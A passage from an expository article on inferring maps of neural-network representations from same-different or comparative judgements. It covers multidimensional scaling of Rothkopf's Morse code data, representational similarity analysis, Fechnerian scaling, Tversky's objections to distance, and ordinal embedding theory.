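# Mapping neural network representations from same-different judgements over inputs

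## Judging pairs of inputs and drawing a map from the answers

An artificial neural network turns each input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into a list of numbers at each of its layers. To learn how a network organises its inputs, researchers can study these lists by comparing many pairs of inputs. For each pair, they decide whether the two count as the same or different, or how alike they are, and then they draw a map on which unlike inputs lie far apart. Psychologists developed this method in the 1950s and 1960s to study human perception, where nobody could observe the internal states directly. Researchers can observe a network's internal states, so they can check the map against them.

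### Why relations and not single activations

Each unit (artificial neuron) in a network produces a number for an input, called the unit's activation. The list of activations for all units in a layer is the input's representation at that layer. If the layer has n units, the representation is a point in n-dimensional space. *Neural tuning and representational geometry* (Kriegeskorte and Wei, 2021) treats populations of neurons in the brain the same way.

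Reading such a list one unit at a time often fails. In Kriegeskorte and Wei's example from vision, a neuron that prefers edges at one angle may respond equally to edges tilted slightly to the left or equally far to the right of that angle, so its activation alone does not determine the edge's orientation. The problem is worse in artificial networks, where individual neurons often respond to several unrelated concepts, as reported in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research. This is called polysemanticity. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that rotating the directions that represent the features is enough to cause it, so it can occur even when the network has not packed more features into a layer than the layer has units, which is a common explanation.

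Suppose a layer has two units, one that responds only to redness and one that responds only to roundness. A red square gives the activations (1, 0) and a grey ball gives (0, 1). Rotating the space by 45 degrees moves the square to (0.71, 0.71) and the ball to (−0.71, 0.71). The second unit now responds to both properties, so someone inspecting it alone couldn't distinguish redness from roundness. The distance between the two points is 1.41 both before and after the rotation.

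One response is to look for better directions than the units themselves, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* finds that this often works. The other is to leave the axes alone and study the distances between response patterns. Kriegeskorte and Wei show that reordering the neurons or rotating the response patterns leaves all the pairwise distances unchanged, and that populations with quite different tuning can share the same geometry. However, one cannot tell from the distances which unit does what. Neuroscientists have accepted a similar limitation. He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) note that even a complete wiring diagram of the worm *C. elegans* was not enough to describe how its nervous system produces its behaviour.

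### The Morse code experiment

In 1957 the psychologist Ernst Rothkopf played pairs of Morse code signals to 598 people who did not know Morse code. After each pair they answered "same" or "different". The 36 signals represented the 26 letters and ten digits. According to *Morse Code Confusions Stimuli Properties*, a description of the recordings, a dot lasted 0.05 seconds and a dash 0.15, with silences of 0.05 seconds in between, so the letter E (one dot) took 0.05 seconds and the digit 0 (five dashes) took 0.95. Each person judged 351 pairs, for about 210,000 answers in all, and every pair occurred in both orders, according to Groenen and Borg (2013) in *The Past, Present, and Future of Multidimensional Scaling*.

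Listeners' answers sometimes depended on the order of the pair. They called B and D "same" in 31% of trials in one order and 62% in the other, whereas for A and B the figures were 4% and 5%. They also failed fairly often to recognise a repetition, answering "different" in 16% of trials where B followed B.

In 1963 Roger Shepard, who had published a computer method for the purpose the year before, turned this table into a map with one point for each signal. Groenen and Borg redraw it from the same data. Long signals lie in one corner and short ones in the opposite corner, and signals higher on the page have more dashes relative to dots. The listeners had only answered "same" or "different", and nobody had asked them about length or about dots and dashes. Yet the two properties that governed their confusions appear as two directions on the map, where they are much easier to see than in a table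 of 1,296 percentages.

### From a table to a map

A dissimilarity matrix is a table with one number for each pair of items, larger when the two are less alike. MathWorks' *Nonclassical Multidimensional Scaling*, a worked example for users of its software, prints the corner of the Morse matrix that covers the first five letters:

| | A (·−) | B (−···) | C (−·−·) | D (−··) | E (·) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
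| A | 0 | 167 | 169 | 159 | 180 |
| B | 167 | 0 | 96 | 79 | 163 |
| C | 169 | 96 | 0 | 141 | 166 |
| D | 159 | 79 | 141 | 0 | 172 |
| E | 180 | 163 | 166 | 172 | 0 |

MathWorks describes these numbers as how often listeners told the two signals apart, but they also depend on how often listeners failed to recognize a repeated signal. Listeners called A the same as itself in 92% of trials and B the same as itself in 84%. They called A and B the same in 4% of trials in one order and 5% in the other, so the entry for A and B is 92 + 84 − 4 − 5 = 167. The sum combines the two orders, which hides the difference between 31% and 62% for B and D.

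Multidimensional scaling means placing the items as points in space so that their distances match the matrix as well as possible. For B, C and D one could do it with a ruler. Draw B and C 96 units apart, then find the spot that is 79 from B and 141 from C:

```
D




   B           C
```

The three distances between B, C and D fit exactly on the page, but no point on it is the required 167 from B, 169 from C and 159 from D for the letter A. A would have to sit about 144 units above the page. With 36 signals, a flat map has 630 distances to match and only 72 coordinates to adjust, so every such map is a compromise, and the methods differ in which properties of the distances they aim to preserve.

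Metric scaling tries to save the numbers themselves: a pair with dissimilarity 160 should lie twice as far apart as a pair with 80. Non-metric scaling tries to save only their order. It replaces each dissimilarity δ by f(δ), where f can be any function that never falls as δ grows, and searches for the points and the f that together make this quantity small:

stress = √( Σ(d − f(δ))² / Σd² )

Here d is the distance between two points on the map, and both sums run over all pairs. Although this method discards the numbers, their order still carries a lot of information when there are many items. *The psychophysical dimensions of similarity among random shapes* recounts Shepard's demonstration that the ranking of the distances constrains the positions of the points more tightly as the number of points rises.

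For the Morse data, MathWorks finds that a two-dimensional metric map fits badly and that a two-dimensional non-metric map has a stress of 0.18, which it rates as poor to fair. Adding a third dimension lowers the stress to 0.12 but doesn't change the interpretation much. Even on the non-metric map, the two shortest signals, E and T, are somewhat out of place. The procedure doesn't supply axes or labels. The map can be rotated freely, and "length" is an interpretation that a person adds after seeing where the signals fell.

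Representational similarity analysis (RSA) compares two systems without needing a map, by correlating their dissimilarity matrices for the same inputs, entry by entry. *Getting aligned on representational alignment* (2023) traces the idea of comparing relations with relations to a 1970 paper by Shepard and Susan Chipman; Nikolaus Kriegeskorte and colleagues gave RSA its name and present form in neuroscience in 2008. Because RSA never matches coordinates, it can compare a layer of 3,072 units with one of 5,120, or a network with a person. Rotating a system's representation doesn't change the correlation, as *NeuroLens* (2026) explains in applying RSA to brain recordings from different days. Doubling every distance in one of the systems doesn't change it either. A dissimilarity matrix is also useful without the correlation. *Task-Induced Representational Invariances Depend on Learning Objective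 in Deep RL* (2026) looks up the entries for pairs of situations that are equivalent under some symmetry of a task, to see whether a network has learned to treat them alike.

### What to ask about a pair

Rothkopf's question, "same or different?", is about the least demanding one can ask, because it doesn't require naming a property to compare. *Fechnerian Scaling* (2021), a treatise on computing distances from such answers, contrasts it with questions of more and less, such as which of two sounds is louder. Those questions require a property named in advance, and rich inputs may not fall into a single order on that property. It may not be clear, for example, which of two faces is more beautiful. Over repeated trials, the same-different answers give a discrimination probability, which is how often a pair is judged different.

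In the top row of the matrix, A differs from the other four letters by 159 to 180, close to the maximum the formula allows, because nearly everyone heard the difference every time. Once that happens, the number cannot grow, however far apart the signals are. Same-different answers therefore help measure distances between similar inputs but provide almost no information about how far apart very different inputs are. This is why Fechnerian scaling adds up small discrimination probabilities along chains of inputs instead of relying on the large ones.

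A graded rating ("how similar are these two colours, from 0 to 10?") covers distant pairs and yields a magnitude from a single trial. But we don't know whether the step from 2 to 3 equals the step from 8 to 9. Groenen and Borg recall that methodologists in the late 1960s refused to treat ratings as real numbers without further proof, which helped motivate non-metric scaling.

Relative choices avoid the need for a scale. In an odd-one-out task, the judge sees three items and picks the one least like the other two. *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* (Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues, 2024) defines the similarity of two images as the probability that they stay together as the third image varies. The choice depends heavily on the third item. Shown a lemon, a tennis ball and a lorry, a judge would pick the lorry, but if an orange replaced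 the lorry, the judge would pick the tennis ball. Averaging over many third items reduces this effect but takes many trials. The 1,854 objects in the study form just over a billion triplets, and even its large human dataset covers only 4.7 million of them.

Putting the answers to any of these questions onto a map assumes that distances are symmetric and that the distance from a thing to itself is zero. The answers from Rothkopf's listeners violated both conditions. The psychologist Amos Tversky argued in 1977 that human similarity judgements in general break the rules of distance. In *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025) consider this objection relevant to AI systems too.

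### Who or what does the judging

For a neural network, the judge can be a formula. In one test in *Global Geometry Is Not Enough for Vision Representations* (2026), a network encodes two pictures of coloured shapes, and the rule returns "same" if the cosine distance between the two representations (one minus the cosine of the angle between them) is below a threshold. For triplets of images, Mahner and colleagues find the two representations with the largest dot product and call the remaining image the odd one out. They used this rule to collect 20 million choices from an image classifier. A formula can be applied any number of times, and it can register any difference in the layer that the chosen measure picks up. But the experimenter chooses the layer, the measure and the threshold, and the rest of the network may not use a difference that the formula detects. Most networks also produce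 the same activations each time for the same input, so a discrimination probability computed from them is either 0 or 1 unless the experimenter adds noise. *Discriminating image representations with principal distortions* (2024) therefore treats responses as random and measures sensitivity by how little the responses to an image and to a slightly distorted copy overlap.

Researchers can also ask a language model to judge similarity in words. Ku and colleagues describe experiments in which models rated the similarity of colours, consonants and musical tones, much as human volunteers would. GPT-3 rated tones an octave apart as more alike than their distance in pitch would suggest, as people do, and scaling turned its ratings into a helix. Asking is often the only way to study a commercial model whose activations are not public. It can reveal only what survives the readout, the part of the system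 that turns a representation into an answer. The wording of the question and the model's training in what to say both affect the readout. For example, Ku and colleagues report that GPT-4 warned against stereotyping when asked directly whether women are poor managers, but tended to pair "Julia" with home and "Ben" with management in a word-association task.

People can also judge images or sounds chosen using the network. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) start from noise and adjust it until it produces nearly the same activations as a natural image or sound at a chosen layer. The resulting inputs, called model metamers, differ physically from the natural ones but are nearly identical to them for the network from that layer on. To test whether the two are also equivalent for people, the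 researchers asked participants to name the object or word rather than make same-different judgements. A person can tell two pictures apart by any difference that registers anywhere in the visual system, even one that has no bearing on what the picture shows, so a same-different test would be too strict for a network with a single task.

*MAME* (Kamao, Ono and colleagues, 2026) does use a discrimination task, but a human participant makes the judgements and the network only supplies directions in which to alter a photograph. The participant sees the original and the altered version for a fifth of a second each, then a third image, and reports which of the two it matches. The answers determine how far the next alteration goes, until the procedure finds the limit of what the person can notice. Because this limit measures human perception along directions taken from the network, it is evidence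 of how well the two systems agree, but only indirect evidence of how the network arranges its inputs.

### When the answers match the inside

Of these judges, the model that answers in words raises the hardest problem, which is whether the behaviour-derived map built from its answers agrees with the activation-derived map built from the distances between its activation vectors. *From Associations to Activations* (Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues, 2026) tests this in eight language models with 5,000 nouns. In one task, the model is given a noun and 16 candidates and picks the two most closely related to it. RSA then compares the matrix built from these choices with one built from the activations. Psychologists who infer a mental map from a person's word associations have always had to assume a similar agreement, which can be measured in a language model.

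A network also has no single internal geometry. The models in that study have between 28 and 42 layers, each with its own distances, and a word's representation changes with the sentence around it. Schiekiera and colleagues extract this representation in four ways, including averaging over 50 sentences from the web and using the wording of the task itself. A map derived from behaviour may match one layer under one prompt but not the others. A model's answers may also leave out distinctions that are clearly present in its activations. The central question about the method is for which layers, tasks and kinds of judgement the behavioural and internal maps agree.

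## Turning discrimination probabilities into distances

To compare a map built from a model's answers with one built from its activations, researchers need distances from both. They can compute distances directly from activation vectors, but "same" and "different" answers give only frequencies. In the Morse experiment, the frequency of "different" answers stopped growing once listeners could tell two signals apart every time. Gustav Theodor Fechner, the German physicist whose 1860 book *Elemente der Psychophysik* began the quantitative study of sensation, measured a large difference by adding up the small differences along the way, which avoids this problem.

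### Fechner's sum and the objections to it

The unit of the sum is the just-noticeable difference, the smallest change that a person detects at a fixed rate, such as 75% of trials. Suppose that someone lifting weights can just notice an increase of 10%. From 100 grams the steps go to 110, 121, 133 and so on, and it takes a little over seven of them to reach 200 grams. It also takes a little over seven to get from 1,000 grams to 2,000. Ernst Heinrich Weber had already found that the just-noticeable difference is a constant fraction of the starting value. If every step counts as one unit of sensation, the difference in sensation between magnitudes a and b is

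D(a, b) = K log(b/a)

where K is a constant for the kind of stimulus.

In *Fechnerian Scaling*, the psychologists Ehtibar Dzhafarov and Hans Colonius defend Fechner's derivation against the long-standing criticism that it contradicts itself. Critics read Fechner as assuming that each just-noticeable step adds exactly one unit, and then treating these finite steps as infinitely small in order to integrate them. With steps of 10%, the resulting formula gives each step a size of about 0.95 instead of 1. According to Dzhafarov and Colonius, Fechner assumed only that the difference in sensation between a and b is some function F of the ratio b/a. Since differences have to add up along a, b and c, F must satisfy F(b/a) + F(c/b) = F(c/a), and the only continuous functions that do are multiples of the logarithm. Fechner then didn't have to assume that just-noticeable steps are equal in size, because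 this follows from Weber's finding.

That seems to answer the mathematical objection, but an empirical one remains. Two steps that are equally hard to notice may not be equally large. Haghiri, Wichmann and von Luxburg (2019), in *Estimation of perceptual scales using ordinal embedding*, note that psychologists have criticised the assumption that they are for over a century, and that discriminability is related to the size of a sensation only indirectly at best. They prefer to ask about plainly visible differences, such as whether one picture looks more like a second or a third. The same problem arises for networks, because a network might separate two inputs easily either because its responses to them are far apart or because those responses vary little from trial to trial. A count of noticeable steps would be the same in both cases.

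Fechner's sum also assumes that the stimuli lie on a line, so that there is only one way to get from one to another. This is true of weights but not of faces, since one face can be changed into another in infinitely many ways.

### Fechnerian scaling

Dzhafarov and Colonius also compute distances by addition, but they don't require the inputs to lie along a line. Their method needs only a table of discrimination probabilities ψ(x, y), which record how often the judge calls y different from x when x comes first and y second. Ünlü, Kiefer and Dzhafarov (2009), in *Fechnerian Scaling in R*, allow the judge to be a person, a technical device or an algorithm.

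The probabilities in such a table aren't yet distances because, as in the Morse experiment, the judge may call an input different from itself, and its answers may depend on the order of the pair. The method can handle both problems if the table has a property that Dzhafarov and Colonius call regular minimality. Each input in first position must have exactly one best match in second position, which is the input the judge least often calls different from it. Matches must also be mutual, so that if y is the best match for x, then x is the best match for y.

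The best match for an input can be a different input. If the second of two identical tones always sounded slightly louder, the best match for a first tone would be a slightly quieter second one. The method then gives the two matching tones a common label, so that the smallest number in every row and every column lies on the diagonal.

To compute distances, we first subtract from each entry the diagonal entry in its row, which also removes any constant tendency to answer "different" (a response bias). Dzhafarov and Colonius call the result, ψ(x, y) − ψ(x, x), a psychometric increment, and we can think of it as the length of a step from x to y. For any two inputs, we add up the lengths along every chain of steps from the first to the second and take the smallest total. We then do the same from the second to the first, and the distance is the sum of the two smallest totals.

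In this example with three inputs, the first table gives the probability of a "different" judgement. Its rows correspond to the input that comes first. The second table gives the costs.

| Probability | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | .10 | .30 | .90 |
| b | .35 | .15 | .40 |
| c | .85 | .45 | .10 |

| Cost | to a | to b | to c |
|---|---|---|---|
| from a | 0 | .20 | .80 |
| from b | .20 | 0 | .25 |
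| from c | .75 | .35 | 0 |

Going from a to c directly costs .80, but going through b costs only .20 + .25 = .45. On the way back the direct step costs .75 and the detour .35 + .20 = .55. The distance between a and c is therefore .45 + .55 = 1.00. No detour helps between neighbours, so a and b are .20 + .20 = .40 apart, and b and c are .25 + .35 = .60 apart. Since .40 + .60 = 1.00, the three points lie on a line:

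```
a-------b-----------c
   .40       .60
```

Without chains, the numbers couldn't be distances. The direct round-trip lengths are .40 between a and b, .60 between b and c, and 1.55 between a and c. These break the triangle inequality, the rule that a detour is never shorter than the direct route.

The straight line should be interpreted cautiously, because the distance from a to c equals the sum of the other two by construction whenever the chain with the smallest total runs through b in both directions. Adding a fourth input might create a chain with a smaller total and shorten the distance between a and c, even if the answers about a, b and c stayed the same.

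One could also start from the second position and subtract the diagonal entry in each column. The path from a to c then has length .55 and the path back has length .45, so the total is still 1.00. Dzhafarov and Colonius prove that the two totals are always equal, because the diagonal entries cancel around a closed loop. This is why they add the lengths in the two directions instead of, for example, taking the larger one.

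Each entry in the Morse matrix shown earlier is the length of the direct round trip between two letters, in percentage points. Among these five letters, no round trip that passes through the same third letter in both directions is shorter than the direct one. The closest to a shortcut is from C to D through B, which has a length of 96 + 79 = 175, compared with 141 directly. Chains shorten distances only if the set contains enough inputs that are close to one another.

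A distance also never exceeds the combined length of the direct steps there and back, because the direct step is itself a permitted chain. For probabilities, this combined length is at most 2. If a judge always tells two inputs apart, a long series of small steps between them might add up to 5, but the method would still return the smaller direct length. Measuring the longer distance requires excluding large steps, and the programs for Fechnerian scaling have an option that removes every step above a chosen length.

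Dzhafarov and Colonius illustrate the method's benefit with images of faces. Observers saw two faces at a time and judged whether they showed the same emotion. Metric scaling of the chain distances gave an acceptably low misfit in two or three dimensions, and adding more hardly reduced it. With non-metric scaling of the direct two-way dissimilarities, the curve of misfit against number of dimensions had a less pronounced bend, which made it harder to tell how many dimensions the map needed. This is only one data set, and locating the bend is partly a matter of judgement.

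### Tversky's objections to distance

Irregular tables are hard to turn into maps, but Tversky (1977), in *Features of Similarity*, thought the problem was the idea of distance itself. In some recognition experiments, people mistake an object for another one more often than they identify it correctly. People also judge North Korea more similar to China than China is to North Korea, and an ellipse more like a circle than a circle is like an ellipse. Tversky explains this asymmetry by proposing that people use the more prominent item as the standard and compare the less prominent one with it.

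Tversky's example against the triangle inequality is that Jamaica is similar to Cuba because they are geographically close, and Cuba was similar to Russia in its politics, but Jamaica and Russia are not similar at all. He admitted that such examples don't strictly refute the inequality, because it concerns sums of distances and so can't be tested with rankings alone.

Fechnerian scaling can handle part of this. If people take x for y more often than for itself, regular minimality may still hold, provided the mismatch is mutual. Otherwise the method doesn't apply to the table as it stands. The programs then either set negative psychometric increments to zero or compute separate distances for the first and second positions. Dzhafarov and Colonius make regular minimality part of the definition of the tables they study, so they don't claim that people's answers always satisfy it.

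For asymmetry, it helps to look at the model that Tversky proposed in place of distance. It treats each object as a set of features and gives the similarity of a to b as

S(a, b) = θ f(A ∩ B) − α f(A − B) − β f(B − A)

Here A ∩ B contains the features that the objects share, A − B those that only a has, and B − A those that only b has. The function f measures how prominent a set of features is, and θ, α and β are weights. If α is larger than β, the distinctive features of a get more weight than those of b, so an obscure country resembles a famous one more than the famous one resembles it.

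We can feed these similarities into the chain construction by setting the length of the step from a to b to S(a, a) − S(a, b). If the prominence of separate features adds up, the length of the round trip is (θ + α + β) times the total prominence of the features that only one of the two objects has. No detour is shorter, and the result is a proper distance. We can therefore still draw a map when similarities are asymmetric in this way, but the map no longer shows which object served as the standard. Researchers who want to know whether a model treats some items as prototypes have to go back to the original table.

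In the same model, if Jamaica is Caribbean, Russia is communist and Cuba is both, then Jamaica differs from Cuba in one feature, Cuba from Russia in one, and Jamaica from Russia in two, which satisfies the triangle inequality. The inequality fails when people judge one pair by geography and the next by politics. If they rate the dissimilarities as 2 for Jamaica and Cuba, 2 for Cuba and Russia, and 9 for Jamaica and Russia, the chain construction replaces the 9 with 4, the sum of the two steps through Cuba.

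This is an improvement if the 9 is unreliable, as large numbers can be, because the smaller steps are then better evidence. But if the 9 accurately reflects people's judgements, the method has discarded real information, and the resulting map looks equally orderly in both cases. Ünlü and colleagues provide an index of how much the chains have changed a table, which is 0 if they changed nothing and about 0.14 for the three-input example above. A high value is a reason to check the individual pairs before trusting the map.

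### Discriminability or introspected similarity

Tversky's examples concern how alike two things seem, while Fechnerian scaling starts from whether a judge can tell them apart. In *Objective foundations for the study of mental qualities*, Rosenthal (2025) argues that a map of mental qualities, such as the reds and greens a person experiences, should rest only on which stimuli the person can tell apart. To discriminate two colours, a person must be in a different perceptual state for each. Each just-noticeable difference between stimuli therefore marks a difference between qualities. One could start from any colour, find its barely discriminable neighbours, and work outward until further changes produce something the person cannot perceive. On this view, the similarity of two qualities depends on how many such steps separate them.

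Rosenthal objects to introspection because nobody can check it. An experimenter can present the same stimulus twice, but has no independent way of knowing whether it produced the same quality both times. He cites experiments in which people were slower and less accurate when they matched colours by subjective appearance than when they matched the colours of the objects themselves. In other work, people consciously judged two very similar colours to be identical, yet registered the difference in a matching task. Questions about similarity can also be obscure, such as whether red is more like turquoise or forest green.

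He concedes that in practice nobody would build a map one step at a time, and he accepts multidimensional scaling as a shortcut, but he doubts that confusion probabilities are robust enough to support it. Shepard's map of Morse signals clearly showed their length and make-up, which is some evidence that confusion probabilities are robust enough, at least for coarse structure.

The harder objection, from the philosopher Austen Clark, is that just-noticeable steps vary in size. Rosenthal replies that this variation is minor compared with the faults of any other measure, and that no measure of similarity exists apart from the number of steps. But the number of steps is a measure only if each step counts as one. The discriminations don't establish that, because the map would fit the same answers if each step among the blues counted as two.

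Kleiner and Ludwig, in *What is a Mathematical Structure of Conscious Experience?*, make a general argument that counts against Rosenthal's reply. A structure can satisfy all the axioms of distance without belonging to experience, since multiplying every distance by a positive constant preserves the axioms. They also require an aspect of experience that changes exactly when the structure does. By that standard, Rosenthal's procedure gives good evidence about which qualities differ and much weaker evidence about how much they differ.

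Rosenthal could answer that there is no further fact about how large a difference is. But people answer questions about plainly visible differences, such as the questions Haghiri and colleagues favour. These questions can be about the pictures, without mentioning inner qualities. If the answers were consistent but did not match the count of steps, it would be hard to dismiss them as faulty introspection.

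### What a deterministic network lacks

Fechnerian scaling needs graded probabilities, and a deterministic network, one that always produces the same activations for the same input, doesn't supply them.

If the rule is to answer "different" whenever two activation vectors differ at all, every input has probability 0 of being judged different from itself and probability 1 of being judged different from any input with other activations. If no two inputs have the same activations, regular minimality and the axioms of distance hold. Tversky mentions such a table to show how weak the axioms are. Every pair of distinct inputs is at distance 2, so the map doesn't show which inputs are closer together. There is also no just-noticeable difference, apart from rounding in the computer's arithmetic, because the rule detects any change in the activations.

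A threshold creates a just-noticeable difference but can break regular minimality. Suppose a single unit's activations for three inputs are 0, 0.6 and 1.2, and two inputs count as "different" when their activations are more than 1 apart. The middle input matches both of the others as well as itself, so it has no unique best match. The steps from the first input to the middle one and from the middle one to the last both have length zero, so the first and last inputs are at distance zero even though they count as different.

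The same puzzle seems to arise with people. The psychologist Duncan Luce wrote in 1956 that a person may be unable to tell each weight in a series from the next and still notice the difference between the first and the last. Dzhafarov and Colonius answer that a match is defined by probabilities over many trials, and that with a suitable definition of matching no such series can exist. That answer doesn't work for a deterministic network with a threshold. One can still count threshold-sized steps along a path, as Fechner did, but cannot use the chain with the smallest total dissimilarity.

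Adding noise to the activations produces graded probabilities, but it also makes the distance between two inputs shrink towards zero as researchers add inputs between them, even though the network hasn't changed. Suppose two inputs have activations 1 apart, and Gaussian noise gives the difference between their noisy activations a standard deviation of 1. The rule again answers "different" when the noisy activations are more than 1 apart. The direct step then has a length of 0.205. With one input halfway between, the two steps have a total length of 0.116, and with nine evenly spaced inputs in between, the ten steps have a total length of only 0.024.

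This happens because, for small gaps, the value assigned to a step grows with the square of the gap, so halving a step quarters its value. Dzhafarov and Colonius rule out such functions and use the squared difference as their example of one that fails. One can fix this by taking the square root of each value before adding. The three totals then become 0.45, 0.48 and 0.49, which are nearly equal. Ünlü and colleagues permit transformed probabilities when there is a good reason for them. But the direct step now gives the smallest total, so one must also forbid long steps. In this example, the sum over many small steps is proportional to length in the Fisher information metric, which measures how sensitive noisy responses are to small changes.

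The noise should also be equally strong for all inputs. Noise added to the pixels may be stronger for some images than for others after passing through the network. An image's best match may then be a slightly less noisy neighbour, whose own best match is less noisy still, so the matches are no longer mutual. Dzhafarov and Colonius prove a general result of this kind for stimuli that vary continuously. If the noise changes smoothly from one stimulus to the next, regular minimality cannot hold when rates of self-confusion differ between stimuli, like the 8% for A and the 16% for B in the Morse experiment.

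A language model that samples its words gives varying answers without added noise. But this variation comes from the sampling, so the probabilities depend on the readout as well as the representation.

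## What a set of comparisons can and cannot determine

When a deterministic network judges pairs by a threshold, all we can do with its answers is count steps.

### Answers from a single threshold

Suppose five inputs have activations of 0, 0.4, 1.1, 1.6 and 2.5 on a single unit, and two inputs count as "same" when their activations are at most 1 apart. Each input then counts as the same as its immediate neighbours and as different from all the others. The first line below shows the activations, and the second shows all that remains of them in the answers:

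```
a-------b-------------c---------d-----------------e

a-----------b-----------c-----------d-----------e
```

The gaps of 0.4, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.9 have become four equal steps. Activations of 0, 0.9, 1.8, 2.7 and 3.6 would have produced the same answers.

The distance from a to e in the chain is at most 4, because no step is longer than 1. If the inputs lie on a line, the distance is also more than 2, because a and c count as different and so do c and e. In a layer with two units, the chain could bend into a pentagon with one side slightly open, and a and e would then be barely more than 1 apart. *Learning random points from geometric graphs or orderings* (Díaz, McDiarmid and Mitsche, 2018) gives a smaller example. If two points both lie within a threshold r of a third point but not of each other, the distance between them can be anything from r to 2r.

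If e moved from 2.5 to 2.7, it would no longer count as the same as d, and the chain would break into two pieces. The answers would then be the same whether e was at 2.7 or at 270.

Adding inputs restores the longer distances. Arias-Castro, Channarond and colleagues (2018), in *On the Estimation of Latent Distances Using Graph Distances*, estimate the distance between two inputs as r times the number of steps in the shortest chain. They prove that the estimate is never too small, and that it exceeds the true distance d by at most

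4(ε/r)d + r

Here ε is the greatest distance from any point in the region the inputs span to the nearest input, so a larger ε means sparser inputs. With r = 1 and ε = 0.01, a true distance of 10 gives an estimate between 10 and 11.4. A true distance of 0.3 gives an estimate of 1, because the method cannot measure anything shorter than one step. The theorem requires ε to be at most a quarter of r, and the five inputs above are too sparse to meet this condition.

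The region must also be convex, meaning that a straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. If it has a hole, chains have to go around the hole, and distances across it are overestimated. A network's activations for natural images may not fill a convex region. If the judge names the k most similar inputs instead of applying a fixed threshold, distances along the edge of the region are underestimated, because neighbours are farther away there and each step is longer. Arias-Castro and colleagues show that adding more inputs does not remove this error.

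Graded probabilities can also give us the distances themselves if the probability of answering "same" at distance d is φ(d) for a known, strictly decreasing function φ. We can then invert φ to get the distance from each probability. If φ is decreasing but otherwise unknown, even perfectly measured probabilities give only the ranking of the distances.

### Recovering a shape from rankings

Ranking the distances between items is nearly enough to determine how the items are arranged. Ordinal embedding places items as points so that their distances satisfy a set of comparisons, such as "the lemon is closer to the tennis ball than to the lorry". Non-metric scaling is one form of it. An odd-one-out choice gives two such comparisons. If the judge picks the lorry from these three items, the lemon is closer to the ball than to the lorry, and the ball is closer to the lemon than to the lorry.

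Shifting, rotating, reflecting or uniformly enlarging a map leaves every comparison unchanged, so comparisons cannot determine the map's position, orientation, handedness or scale. With few items, they also leave much of its shape undetermined. For example, suppose A is at 0 on a line, B is at 1, and C lies somewhere beyond B. If B is closer to A than to C, then C can be anywhere past 2.

This freedom disappears as the items fill in the space. If an item on a line is almost equally far from two others, it must lie almost halfway between them. A dense set contains a near-midpoint for every pair, then near-midpoints for the halves, and so on, which divides the distance between the pair into nearly equal parts. Researchers had conjectured since the 1960s that all the comparisons together approximately fix the shape of a large finite set. Kleindessner and Luxburg (2014) proved this in *Uniqueness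 of Ordinal Embedding*.

Their proof uses comparisons between any two pairs, such as whether A and B are closer together than C and D. Arias-Castro (2015), in *Some Theory for Ordinal Embedding*, extended the result to comparisons that share an item, which are easier for people to answer. Arias-Castro also showed that, with comparisons between any two pairs, the error shrinks at least in proportion to the largest gap between the items. Terada and Luxburg (2014), in *Local Ordinal Embedding*, argue that comparisons among near neighbours are enough when the set is large. However, Arias-Castro notes that part of their argument rests on a proof that appears incomplete.

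These theorems assume that the items fill a connected region, but a network's representations may form separate clusters. Suppose one group of inputs fills the interval from 0 to 1 and another fills the interval from 10 to 11. Moving the second group to between 20 and 21 changes none of the comparisons, because every distance between the groups grows by the same amount and was already larger than every distance within them. Similarly, if a classifier puts dogs in one cluster and lorries in another, comparisons can reveal the arrangement inside each cluster but may not determine how far apart the clusters are.

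The theorems also assume the number of dimensions is known. In practice the researcher has to choose it, although newer methods such as *LORE* (2026) estimate it together with the positions.

Díaz and colleagues show that rankings can locate points more precisely than threshold answers. They scatter n points at random over a square of area n. From answers about whether each pair lies within a distance r, they recover every position to within about r, up to rotations and reflections of the square. When they instead rank all the other points by distance from each point, the error falls below 1.197√(log n). For 10,000 points in a square with sides of 100, that is about 3.6, whereas their theorem for threshold answers applies only when r is well above 7. They convert ranks into distances by counting how many points lie closer to a corner than a given point does. This works because they know that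 the points are spread evenly, but a researcher usually doesn't know this about a network's activations.

### How many comparisons a map needs

A triplet comparison determines which of two items is closer to a third, and fifty items allow 58,800 such comparisons. Jamieson and Nowak, in *Low-Dimensional Embedding using Adaptively Selected Ordinal Data*, prove that mapping n items in d dimensions requires at least on the order of d·n·log n comparisons. Placing a new item among k others requires ranking those k items by their distance from it. The number of possible rankings grows roughly as k to the power 2d. Each yes-or-no answer can at best halve the number of candidates, so placing each item takes at least on the order of d·log k answers.

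Haghiri and colleagues use this formula, with base-2 logarithms, as a rule of thumb. For 50 items in two dimensions, it gives about 570 comparisons, whereas sorting all the pairwise distances would take about 12,570. For the 1,854 objects in Mahner and colleagues' study, it gives about 20,000 comparisons per dimension. By this rule, the study's 4.7 million human choices are more than enough even for a map with 50 dimensions, as long as the choices aren't too noisy.

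The number of randomly chosen comparisons needed depends on whether the goal is an exact result or good predictions on average. Jamieson and Nowak show that a random selection must include almost all the comparisons before it settles every remaining one. For an exact result, they propose asking only questions whose answers don't already follow from earlier ones. *Finite Sample Prediction and Recovery Bounds for Ordinal Embedding* (Jain, Jamieson and Nowak, 2016) finds that a random selection on the order of d·n·log n is enough for a map that predicts new answers well on average, even if some of the answers used to build it are wrong. Such a map can be wrong about a few close calls, but it is normally all a researcher needs.

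Jain and colleagues also show how to recover actual distances when the judge's choices are graded. In one of their models, the probability of calling j closer to i than k is

p = 1 / (1 + exp(D_ij − D_ik))

where D is the squared distance. A judge that chooses j in 73% of trials therefore reveals that D_ik is larger than D_ij by 1. Such differences leave one number open, since adding the same amount to every squared distance changes none of them. Three points on a line at 0, 1 and 3 have squared distances of 1, 4 and 9. Adding 3 gives 4, 7 and 12, which belong to a triangle with sides of 2, 2.65 and 3.46. The judge would make the same choices with the same probabilities in both cases, but only the first set fits on a line. Knowing that the map has few dimensions settles the matter.

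### A judge with a limited range

These results assume that the closer item has an advantage however far away both items are. Nurisso, Fernando and colleagues (2025), in *Bound by semanticity*, study what happens when it doesn't. In their simplest model, the similarity of two inputs is

g(x, y) = 1 if their distance is at most ε, and Δ otherwise

The distance ε is the judge's resolution, and Δ is a noise level, which we can first set to zero. A larger ε means that the judge registers similarity over a longer range, not that it makes finer distinctions.

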